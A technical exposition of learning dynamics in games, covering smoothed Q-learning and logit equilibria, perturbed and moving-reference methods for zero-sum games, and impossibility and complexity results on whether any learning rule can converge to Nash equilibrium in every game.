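This is the forgetting rule from the experiments on random games, with α = eta · tau. Reinforcement learning researchers call it smoothed Q-learning. In that version, each player keeps a running average Q(a) of what action a earns and plays a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/tau), which produces the same strategies.

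Play comes to rest when every player's strategy satisfies

x_i(a) = exp(v_i(a; x)/tau) / Σ_b exp(v_i(b; x)/tau)

Such a profile is a logit equilibrium, or quantal response equilibrium. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced it in 1995 as a model of people who make mistakes, but make them less often when the loss in payoff is larger. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, use the fact that the logit equilibria of a game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the altered game.

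### What the perturbation costs in accuracy

At a logit equilibrium, x_i is a best reply in the altered game, so it does at least as well there as playing any action a for certain. A pure strategy has no entropy. Writing H(x_i) for the entropy of x_i, we get

u_i(x) + tau · H(x_i) ≥ v_i(a; x)

Player i can therefore gain at most tau · H(x_i) by switching. The entropy of a mixed strategy over m actions is at most log m, so a logit equilibrium is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with epsilon at most tau log m. With ten actions, a temperature tau of 0.01/log 10, or about 0.0043, is low enough to keep epsilon within 0.01.

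The gain from switching is always below this bound, because the entropy equals log m only at the even mix, where all actions earn the same and the gain is zero. In *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) show that the exact gain is tau · [H(x_i) + log x_i(a*)], where a* is the player's most probable action. For ten actions the bracketed term is at most about 1.10, so a temperature of about 0.0091 guarantees a gain of at most 0.01.

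### Zero-sum games converge at any temperature

Let p be a logit equilibrium and let E be the energy relative to it, the sum of the divergences KL(p_i, x_i). By the earlier formula for the energy, with the altered payoffs in place of the original ones,

dE/dt = Σ_i Σ_a [x_i(a) − p_i(a)] · [v_i(a; x) − tau log x_i(a)]

At p, the altered payoff v_i(a; p) − tau log p_i(a) is the same for every action, so subtracting it inside the second bracket changes nothing. This gives

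dE/dt = Σ_i Σ_a [x_i(a) − p_i(a)] · [v_i(a; x) − v_i(a; p)] − tau Σ_i [KL(p_i, x_i) + KL(x_i, p_i)]

The first sum expands into the two players' total payoffs at the four profiles (x_1, x_2), (p_1, x_2), (x_1, p_2) and (p_1, p_2). In a zero-sum game every one of these totals is zero, so

dE/dt = −tau Σ_i [KL(p_i, x_i) + KL(x_i, p_i)] ≤ −tau · E

The energy shrinks at least as fast as e^(−tau · t). The argument works for any logit equilibrium, so there can be only one, even if the original game has many Nash equilibria. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove prove this in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) for networks of zero-sum games, including versions with rescaled payoffs, and for players with different temperatures.

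Every player needs a positive temperature for learning to reach the same outcome reliably. Leonardos and colleagues simulated a network of seven players, each trying to match one neighbour and differ from the other. Without any perturbation, the odd-numbered players always settled on the same action, while the even-numbered players ended up with a different mix of actions in each of 100 runs. When only the first three players had positive temperatures, the final mixes of players 4 and 6 still varied between runs. When all seven players had positive temperatures, every run reached the same outcome.

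The proof is for continuous time, and discrete steps add a condition on the learning rate. Near the centre of Matching Pennies, each round of perturbed MWU multiplies the energy by

(1 − eta · tau)² + eta²

This is below 1 only if eta is less than about 2 · tau. The best choice is eta ≈ tau, which reduces the energy by a fraction of about tau² per round. At tau = 0.1 this is 1% per round, as fast as optimistic MWU with eta = 0.1. At tau = 0.0043 the energy takes about 53,000 rounds to fall by a factor of e, so getting an accurate answer with a fixed low temperature is slow.

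### A threshold in other games

In potential games, smoothed Q-learning also converges at any positive temperature, and forgetting can remove the long delays. In the four-action spiral with eta = 0.5 and tau = 0.01, an unused action's deficit reflects only the last few hundred rounds, so play leaves the cell worth 8 after at most about 420 rounds, compared with 672,000 under plain MWU.

A perturbation can also remove inferior equilibria. The coordination game has three logit equilibria when tau is below about 0.32 and only one above it. At tau = 0.33, both players end up choosing A with probability 0.998 from any starting point that uses both actions, and the equilibrium gap is 0.005.

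In general games the first sum in dE/dt may be nonzero and may push play outwards. Its size depends on how strongly players affect one another. Let δ be the influence bound, the most that one opponent can change the payoff of any single action by switching actions. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras prove that smoothed Q-learning in continuous time converges to a unique logit equilibrium in every finite game if every player's temperature exceeds δ(N − 1).

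The energy formula gives a slightly better condition when the temperatures are equal. Let d_i be the sum of the absolute differences between x_i and p_i.

1. If opponent j plays x_j instead of p_j, no action's payoff changes by more than δ · d_j/2.
2. The first sum is therefore at most (δ/2) Σ_i Σ_j d_i d_j over pairs of different players, which is at most (δ/2)(N − 1) Σ_i d_i².
3. By Pinsker's inequality, KL(p_i, x_i) + KL(x_i, p_i) is at least d_i².

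The energy therefore falls whenever tau exceeds δ(N − 1)/2. For two players, this threshold cannot be lowered in general. If each player has two actions, and both earn δ when their actions match and nothing otherwise, there are three logit equilibria at every temperature below δ/2.

The factor N − 1 makes the condition hard to satisfy in games with many players. In the simulations of random games in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024), the critical temperature also rises with the number of players. But if each player interacts with only a few neighbours, Hussain and colleagues show in their network paper that the number of neighbours can replace N − 1, so the threshold need not grow with the size of the network. They also propose that a central coordinator choose the temperatures to keep play stable while moving it closer to a Nash equilibrium.

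### When no temperature is both high and low enough

Three players sit in a circle, and each chooses heads or tails, wanting to differ from the previous player. A player who chooses heads against tails earns 1, a player who chooses tails against heads earns 4, and matching earns nothing. In the only Nash equilibrium, each plays heads with probability 0.2. Hussain and colleagues test smoothed Q-learning on a family of these games, replacing the 4 with an adjustable parameter.

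The influence bound is 4, so their theorem requires a temperature above 8. Each player's payoff depends on only one other player, which lowers the energy argument's threshold to 2. Linearising the dynamics around the logit equilibrium also gives the temperature at which it starts to attract nearby play.

| Temperature | Probability of heads at the logit equilibrium | Gap | Convergence in continuous time |
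|---|---|---|---|
| 0.036 | 0.21 | 0.01 | repels almost all nearby play |
| 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.13 | begins to attract nearby play |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.36 | from every mixed start above this temperature |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.60 | threshold in the general theorem |

A gap of 0.01 requires a temperature of at most 0.036, but convergence requires one at least fourteen times higher, so no fixed temperature achieves both. The smallest gap the method can reach here is about 0.13, on payoffs that range from 0 to 4.

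Convergence can also lower the players' total payoff. At the Nash equilibrium of this game, the three players together earn 2.4 per round. They earn 5 at each of the six pure profiles where they don't all choose the same action, and without perturbation, play cycles close to these profiles. Hussain and colleagues found that total payoff fell as they raised the temperature in this game and in a three-player version of Shapley's game. It also fell on average across 35 random games.

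### Moving the reference strategy

In zero-sum games, we can remove the remaining error without lowering the temperature. The entropy reward is, up to a constant, a penalty of tau times the divergence KL(x_i, r_i), where the reference strategy r_i is the even mix. If every player's r_i were an equilibrium strategy, the penalty would not move the equilibrium. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, therefore let play settle, take the resulting strategies as the new references, and repeat.

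The equilibrium x′ of a stage with reference r satisfies

x′_i(a) ∝ r_i(a) · exp(v_i(a; x′)/tau)

This is the implicit step from the last section, with a learning rate of 1/tau. Players cannot take that step directly, but ordinary learning within a stage converges to it. In Matching Pennies, a completed stage multiplies the energy near the centre by tau²/(1 + tau²), which is one half at tau = 1 and about one hundredth at tau = 0.1. A higher temperature requires more stages, but each stage converges faster and allows a larger learning rate.

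Perolat and colleagues prove that the energy relative to any Nash equilibrium falls from one stage to the next by at least the divergence between the new reference and the old one. They conclude that the references converge to a Nash equilibrium if all equilibria are interior, and conjecture that this condition is unnecessary. The result covers sequential games with hidden information, such as poker, where the penalty applies at every decision.

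They tested neural-network versions on four small games. In Leduc poker, a simplified poker with 936 information states, they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.05 and reached a gap of 0.10, summed over both players. An earlier method based on fictitious play had reached 0.12. Lowering the temperature much further sometimes made learning diverge. With a moving reference, learning converged even at very high temperatures.

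The largest application is DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego that Perolat and coauthors at DeepMind described in 2022. Stratego players cannot see each other's pieces, and its game tree has about 10^535 nodes. DeepNash learned by playing itself with a moving reference. It won at least 97% of its games against earlier programs and 84% of its ranked games against expert humans on an online platform. These results show strong play, but nobody can compute the equilibrium gap in a game of this size.

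### Mutation and slingshots

Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki (2022), in *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games*, use a different perturbation. They add μ · [r_i(a) − x_i(a)]/x_i(a) to the payoff of each action. With the entropy regulariser, continuous play then follows the replicator equation with the extra term μ · [r_i(a) − x_i(a)], which biologists use to model mutation. Where play comes to rest,

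v_i(a; x) − u_i(x) = μ · [1 − r_i(a)/x_i(a)] < μ

so the gap is below μ whatever the number of actions. For a tolerance of 0.01, μ = 0.01 is enough with ten actions or a thousand.

In two-player zero-sum games, Abe and colleagues prove that play approaches this resting point exponentially fast. The rate is at least μ times the smallest ratio, across actions, of an action's reference probability to its probability at the resting point. With ten actions, a uniform reference strategy and a nearly pure resting point, that ratio is about 0.1, so the guaranteed rate is about μ/10.

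Their experiments used biased rock-paper-scissors, random games with 10 or 50 actions per player, and a game with many equilibria. With eta = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, the gap levelled off sooner under the mutation rule than under FTRL or optimistic FTRL. When they also reset the reference every 4,000 rounds in the two small games and every 20,000 in the random games, the gap fell quickly towards zero.

*Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (Abe, Ariu and colleagues, 2023) gives a convergence rate for the moving-reference approach, calling the reference a slingshot strategy. Its main version is mirror descent with squared Euclidean distance as both the penalty on movement and the perturbation. If players reset the reference every so many rounds, with that number proportional to log T, the gap of current play after T rounds is of order log T/√T. This holds in all networks of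 pairwise zero-sum games and requires neither a unique nor an interior equilibrium.

The proof shows that the distance to the perturbed equilibrium shrinks exponentially within a stage. Across stages, the distance the reference moves shrinks like one over the square root of the number of stages, and the gap is proportional to that distance. The learning rate must stay below 2μ/(3μ² + 8L²), where L measures how fast payoffs change with strategies, so a weak perturbation again requires small steps. For the KL version, Abe and colleagues also prove convergence without interior equilibria, but only for an idealised scheme in which every stage runs to completion.

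They compared three versions with MWU and optimistic MWU in three-player biased rock-paper-scissors and in random three-player games with 10 and 50 actions, averaging over 100 runs. All three did better than both baselines, and the Euclidean version was fastest. Adding Gaussian noise to the payoffs did not change the ranking.

### When players see only sampled actions

The results so far in this section mostly assume that players know their exact expected payoffs. If players see only the actions that others draw, strict equilibria still attract play, as we saw earlier, but most zero-sum games have no strict equilibrium.

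Suppose the opponent in Matching Pennies plays the even mix forever. Each observed coin shifts the matcher's lead for heads up or down by 2, so after t rounds the lead is typically about 2√t in size. The falling learning rate that guarantees a regret of order √T is about 0.83/√t here, so the matcher's log-odds have a standard deviation of about 1.7 however long play lasts. In any late round, the matcher's probability of heads has roughly a one in three chance of being outside 0.16 to 0.84.

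Vidya Muthukumar, Soham Phade and Anant Sahai proved in 2020 that this problem is general. In competitive games where each player has two actions and the equilibrium is mixed, the players' strategies cannot converge to equilibrium if they use optimal-regret rules that respond monotonically to the opponent's average play. The result extends to common forms of optimistic FTRL. To achieve optimal regret, a player must react to leads of order √t, because an opponent with a small real bias may produce leads no larger than that. Chance also produces leads of this size, and the player cannot tell the two apart. With a learning rate of order t^(−3/4), the effect of chance would fade, but the regret guarantee would weaken to order T^(3/4).

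A perturbation limits the noise by gradually reducing the influence of old draws. Near the even mix in Matching Pennies, the log-odds under perturbed MWU with sampled actions vary around zero with a variance of about 2 · eta/tau. With tau = 0.1 and eta = 0.001, each player's probability of heads typically stays within 0.035 of one half. This variation persists at a constant learning rate, so exact convergence requires eta to shrink relative to tau.

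In simulations by Abe and colleagues with payoff-only feedback, the mutation rule settled near its resting point, while optimistic FTRL did not converge. They had no theorem for this case. In 2023 Yang Cai, Haipeng Luo, Chen-Yu Wei and Weiqiang Zheng proved the first convergence rate for current play in zero-sum games with payoff-only feedback, T^(−1/8), using an entropy perturbation that shrinks over time. Côme Fiegel and coauthors showed in 2025 that no rule can guarantee a rate better than T^(−1/4) if the players learn without communicating. They also gave two algorithms that achieve this rate, one of which uses regularisation.

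The table shows how many rounds each rate needs to reach a gap of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| What converges | Feedback | Rate | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average play | own payoff only | T^(−1/2) | 10^4 |
| Current play, best possible | own payoff only | T^(−1/4) | 10^8 |
| Current play, shrinking entropy term | own payoff only | T^(−1/8) | 10^16 |
| Current play, slingshot method | all payoffs, with noise | T^(−1/10) | 10^20 |

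The last row has the slowest rate even though its players get more information, probably because the analysis is loose. Requiring current play to converge, not just average play, raises the number of rounds from about ten thousand to at least a hundred million.

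## Whether any learning rule could converge in every game

Forecasts and perturbations make current play converge in some games but not in others, and nobody has found a practical rule that converges to a Nash equilibrium in every finite game. Several theorems help explain why, but each applies only to rules that meet certain conditions on what players know, how they choose, or how much they compute and communicate. Rules that search at random don't meet some of these conditions, and they reach approximate equilibria, but very slowly.

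### Players who ignore each other's payoffs

A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's moves may depend on everyone's strategies and the player's own payoff function, but not on anyone else's payoff function. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in all games, even among games with a single equilibrium. They assume that time is continuous, that the rule has no randomness, and that each strategy's rate of change is a smooth function of the current strategies. They also require play that starts near the equilibrium to converge to it exponentially fast.

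Convergence is easy without the restriction on information, because all players can move straight towards the equilibrium. But the equilibrium's location depends on everyone's payoffs.

The proof uses a game by James Jordan, the earlier example of a game outside the standard classes. Three players sit in a circle, and each wants to differ from the next. Suppose player i earns a_i for playing heads when the next player plays tails, 1 for playing tails when the next player plays heads, and 0 for matching. In the only equilibrium, the next player plays heads with probability a_i/(a_i + 1), which makes player i indifferent between heads and tails. In Jordan's game every a_i is 1, so each player plays heads with probability 1/2.

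1. Player 1's equilibrium probability depends only on a_3. A small change in a_3 can therefore make (y, ½, ½) the only equilibrium, for any y near ½.
2. A convergent rule has to stand still at an equilibrium, so player 1 does not move at (y, ½, ½) in that changed game.
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in the changed game and in Jordan's game. An uncoupled player 1 therefore does not move at (y, ½, ½) in Jordan's game either.
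4. Near the even mix, then, player 1's speed does not depend on player 1's own probability. The same is true of the other two players, so the linearised dynamics have zeros on the diagonal and their eigenvalues sum to zero. They cannot all have negative real parts, which attraction at an exponential rate requires.

Under the replicator dynamics the eigenvalues are −0.5 and 0.25 ± 0.43i, so play spirals away from the even mix.

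FTRL is uncoupled because each player's scores sum only that player's own payoffs. The continuous-time rule also meets the theorem's other assumptions when the penalty is smooth and steep, like the entropy. The Euclidean rule meets them near a fully mixed equilibrium, where no probability has reached zero. Volume preservation already shows that mixed equilibria do not attract all nearby play under FTRL. The theorem shows that the same obstacle applies to every other smooth uncoupled rule, including rules not designed to raise payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that in two-player zero-sum and potential games a player's own payoffs reveal the opponent's, and some uncoupled rules converge in these games.

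The theorem concerns exact equilibria. Smoothed Q-learning is uncoupled, and in Jordan's game, play that starts near the even mix converges to it at any temperature above 0.25. But in games with slightly different payoffs, the rule's resting point is a little away from the Nash equilibrium, so smoothed Q-learning is not an exception to the theorem.

### Equilibria that form a loop

Milionis and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem that applies even if players know each other's payoffs. It covers any rule under which the next profile is a continuous, deterministic function of the current one. Their example is a game by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens:

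| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Action 2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Action 3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Action 1 is always a best reply. Action 2 is also a best reply if the opponent never plays action 1, and action 3 is a best reply if the opponent never plays action 3. The game has six pure equilibria: (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1). Neighbours in this list differ in one player's action, counting the last and first as neighbours, and every mixture of two neighbours is also an equilibrium. The equilibria therefore form a closed loop with six sides.

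Milionis and colleagues require a rule's chain recurrent set, the set of profiles to which play can return with arbitrarily small nudges, to be exactly the set of equilibria. In this game, the whole loop of equilibria would then have to attract all play. The rule would continuously compress the strategy space, which has no hole, into a thin band around the loop, which has a hole. This is impossible, just as a disc cannot be pressed onto its rim without tearing. The proof makes this argument precise with the Conley index, an algebraic description of the shape of an attracting set. Any rule's chain recurrent set must therefore leave out some equilibria or include profiles that are not equilibria. A rule that sends all play to one fixed equilibrium leaves out the rest of the loop, so the theorem does not rule out convergence from every starting point.

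MWU with a constant learning rate meets the theorem's assumptions, because the current strategies determine the next ones. In this game, its current play still approaches a Nash equilibrium from every start that uses all the actions. Action 1 never earns less than the others, so its leads never shrink, and the argument used for the bargaining game applies. Every equilibrium is a rest point of MWU, so the theorem implies that the chain recurrent set also includes profiles that are not equilibria. One is (3, 3), where two players who start by playing action 3 with certainty stay forever, although each could gain 1 by switching to action 1. The theorem does not show that play fails to converge from typical starts.

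Several versions of FTRL fall outside the theorem. With Euclidean FTRL, the same strategies can lead to different next steps, depending on the scores that produced them. With a decreasing learning rate, the next step also depends on the round. Optimistic MWU uses the previous round's payoffs, and rules based on sampled actions are random.

The approximate version of the impossibility result replaces the equilibria with all epsilon-equilibria. In the Kohlberg-Mertens game, these form a thickened loop whose hole closes at some epsilon between 0.09 and 0.12, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a smaller epsilon, such as 0.03, the hole remains after small changes in the payoffs, so the impossibility holds for a set of games with positive measure. Like the exact version, the approximate version does not rule out a rule that always settles at one particular equilibrium.

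Almost all two-player games are non-degenerate, meaning that no mixed strategy that uses k actions has more than k best replies. For every such game, Milionis and colleagues give a learning rule whose chain recurrent set is exactly the set of equilibria. The rule picks one equilibrium and moves play straight towards it, at a speed proportional to the sum of what the players could gain by deviating. Players have to know the equilibrium before they can follow this rule, so the difficulty becomes computing it.

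### Limits on computation and communication

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is complete for a class of problems called PPAD, so a fast method for it, meaning one that takes a number of steps polynomial in the size of the input, would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Computer scientists proved this in 2006 and soon extended it to epsilon-equilibria when epsilon shrinks like one over a power of the number of actions. A fast method would imply that P equals PPAD, which most of them doubt.

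One round of FTRL takes little computation. If FTRL, or any other rule that takes little computation per round, reached such an epsilon-equilibrium of every two-player game in polynomially many rounds, P would equal PPAD. Convergence after exponentially many rounds remains possible.

A fixed tolerance epsilon, such as 0.01, makes the two-player problem easier. A 2003 algorithm by Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta searches through mixes of a few equally weighted actions. With m actions per player, it takes about m^(log m) steps for any fixed epsilon. In 2016 Aviad Rubinstein proved that for some constant epsilon this running time is essentially the best possible, assuming that PPAD problems require exponential time. A constant epsilon helps less when there are many players. Rubinstein showed in 2015 that for some constant epsilon the problem is PPAD-complete even when each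 player has two actions and plays separate two-player games with at most three neighbours.

All these results concern large games. If two players have three actions each, there are only seven sets of actions that each player could use with positive probability, so a program can find an equilibrium by checking the 49 possible pairs of sets.

Communication sets another limit, which doesn't depend on unproved assumptions about computation. Suppose each player knows only their own payoffs, as under an uncoupled rule, but has unlimited computing power. Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour showed in 2010 that the players must exchange a number of bits exponential in the number of players to reach an exact equilibrium. Yakov Babichenko and Rubinstein extended this in 2017 to approximate equilibria with a constant epsilon. For two players with m actions each, Mika Göös and Rubinstein proved in 2018 that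 the number of bits must grow almost as fast as m², which is about as many bits as one player would need to describe their whole payoff table.

These bounds imply a minimum number of rounds, because learners exchange information only through play. If n players have two actions each and see only sampled actions, a round conveys at most n bits, so they need exponentially many rounds in the worst case. If two players see each other's mixed strategies to a fixed precision, a round conveys about m numbers, so they need almost m rounds. The bounds also cover randomized rules, so no uncoupled rule can be fast in every game with many players.

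### One Lyapunov function for all games

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, study whether a locally tractable learning rule could converge in every game. They call a rule locally tractable if players can compute each step in polynomial time, even if convergence takes exponentially many steps.

The rule that moves straight toward a fixed equilibrium fails this test. One step determines a line through the equilibrium, and finding an equilibrium on a given line takes polynomial time. If the step could also be computed in polynomial time, P would equal PPAD.

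Biggar and colleagues also construct a rule for non-degenerate games that can reach any equilibrium, depending on where play starts. The rule divides the strategy space into slabs, each with its own equilibrium, and blends the directions near the boundaries to keep the motion continuous. One step from a random profile is then almost certainly enough to determine whether the game has more than one equilibrium, because play heads exactly for an equilibrium only when there is just one. Deciding whether a game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, so a version of this rule that was quick to compute would imply that NP equals RP, meaning that randomized algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

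Their most general theorem concerns Lyapunov functions. Suppose that a locally tractable rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, and that some function that players can also compute in polynomial time improves at every step until play reaches the equilibrium. Then local search can find an equilibrium by applying the rule from any starting point until the function can't improve further. Problems that can be solved by local search of this kind form the class PLS, so all of PPAD would lie inside PLS. PPAD would then equal CLS, the overlap of PPAD and PLS. Most complexity theorists believe that PPAD and CLS are different.

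This makes a single, easily computed Lyapunov function for all games unlikely. For example, the equilibrium gap is easy to compute and is zero exactly at the equilibria, so a rule with easily computed steps that lowered the gap in every round of every game until play reached an equilibrium would imply that PPAD equals CLS.

The successful Lyapunov arguments avoid this problem by using special features of particular classes of games. The potential can be computed directly from the payoffs. Computing the energy requires an equilibrium, which is easy to find in two-player zero-sum games and harmonic games but not in general games. The theorem does not rule out a Lyapunov function that exists but that nobody can compute quickly.

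Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the impossibility holds even without the Lyapunov function. Their Impossibility Conjecture states that if a locally tractable rule converges to Nash equilibria in every game, then P equals PPAD. They also explain why it may be hard to prove. The usual strategy would be to query the rule as a black box for its steps at polynomially many profiles, then compute an equilibrium from the answers. But an opponent can answer every query with a tiny step of a standard rule that shifts probability towards actions with above-average payoffs. Anyone can compute these steps, so the answers add no information. The opponent can then always extend the answers to a rule that does converge, by sending play from everywhere outside tiny balls around the queried profiles directly to an equilibrium. Unless P equals PPAD, no proof of this kind can work.

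FTRL is locally tractable and fails to converge in Shapley's game, so we don't need the conjecture to show that it doesn't converge in every game. The conjecture concerns rules that nobody has invented yet.

### Searching at random

Players who choose at random until they reach an equilibrium, and then stay there, would eventually succeed in any game with a pure equilibrium. But no player can recognise an equilibrium alone, since that requires knowing whether the others are also satisfied. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, work out how much memory uncoupled players need to overcome this problem.

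Players who remember only the last round can fail even if they randomise. In a three-by-three example with one pure equilibrium, at every pair of actions at least one player is best-replying. That player must stay, because the opponent's unknown payoffs might make the current pair the only equilibrium. If neither player is using their equilibrium action, at most one can move, so they can't both switch to it at once. If one player is already using their equilibrium action, the other is best-replying and stays. Play therefore never reaches the equilibrium unless it starts there.

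A learning rule that remembers only the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium with probability one in every game that has one. If no player changed actions between those rounds, each player whose action is a best reply repeats it. In all other cases, players pick actions at random. Play therefore settles only when every player, checking their own payoffs, is already playing a best reply.

A game with N players and m actions each has m^N pure profiles. If only one of them is an equilibrium, random play has to hit it twice in a row, which takes roughly m^(2N) rounds. For two players with five actions that is about 650 rounds, compared with 770,500 for FTRL in the five-action spiral. For ten players with ten actions it is about 10^20. The rule that Johnston and colleagues studied in random games requires players to remember only one round. Their theorem covers games in which the number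 of actions grows with N, but no faster than about √(N/log N).

Mixed equilibria require players to repeat whole blocks of play. In another rule by Hart and Mas-Colell, players choose at random until the last K rounds exactly repeat the K rounds before them. Each player then checks whether their own frequencies in the block are nearly a best reply to the others' frequencies. If everyone is satisfied, they all play those frequencies as mixed strategies from then on, which requires them to remember that the search is over. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that current strategies cannot converge to approximate equilibria in every game if players base their choices only on a fixed number of recent rounds. This is because the same recent history can arise in two games where a player has the same payoffs but needs different strategies.

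The wait is enormous. For two players with ten actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.2, the proof uses blocks of 200 rounds. Random play has a one in 10^400 chance of repeating a given block.

*Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) gives a learning rule for two players who each see only their own payoffs and need not know that they have an opponent.

1. Each player picks a mixed strategy from a fine grid and keeps it for a long period of s rounds.
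2. In a small random fraction of rounds, the player tries an action chosen uniformly at random instead.
3. At the end of the period, the player compares the average payoff from each tried action with the average payoff from the mixed strategy.
4. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, the player draws a new strategy at random, with every strategy on the grid possible. Otherwise the player keeps the old one.

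Away from equilibrium, at least one player usually notices a better action and draws a new strategy, and eventually both players' strategies are near an equilibrium. Once there, a player abandons a good strategy only after an unlucky run of payoffs, which becomes exponentially rare as s grows. The players therefore spend far more time near equilibrium than searching. At every late enough time, their strategies form an epsilon-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − epsilon. The players still leave equilibrium occasionally, but tightening the parameters slowly over time makes play converge in probability to the set of equilibria.

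With two actions per player and epsilon = 0.1, the bounds in Foster and Young's proof require a grid of about 54,000 strategies per player and a period of about 7 × 10^17 rounds. Shorter periods may work in practice, but the proof does not cover them.

*Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing* (Germano and Lugosi, 2007) extended the rule to any number of players. Satisfied players also redraw their strategies with a small probability, and the periods lengthen as the tolerances shrink. After each change of parameters, a player with little regret searches only near their latest strategy, so that good equilibria are not lost. The players' current strategies then converge with probability one to a single Nash equilibrium in almost all games. To reach an epsilon-equilibrium in every game, each player first adds a small random amount to each of their payoffs, which with probability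 one removes the ties that cause the exceptions.

In Germano and Lugosi's analysis, the number of rounds grows like (1/epsilon)^C, where C is at least proportional to the players' total number of actions. They contrast this with approximate correlated equilibria, which uncoupled players can reach in a number of rounds that grows like 1/epsilon² and only logarithmically with the number of actions.

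FTRL cannot use this kind of search without becoming a different rule. Players who search at random must sometimes choose strategies that look bad, and FTRL gives such strategies less and less weight as evidence accumulates. Hart and Mas-Colell note that in Jordan's game, even players who only avoid their currently worst action cycle forever, because with two actions they always play the best reply.
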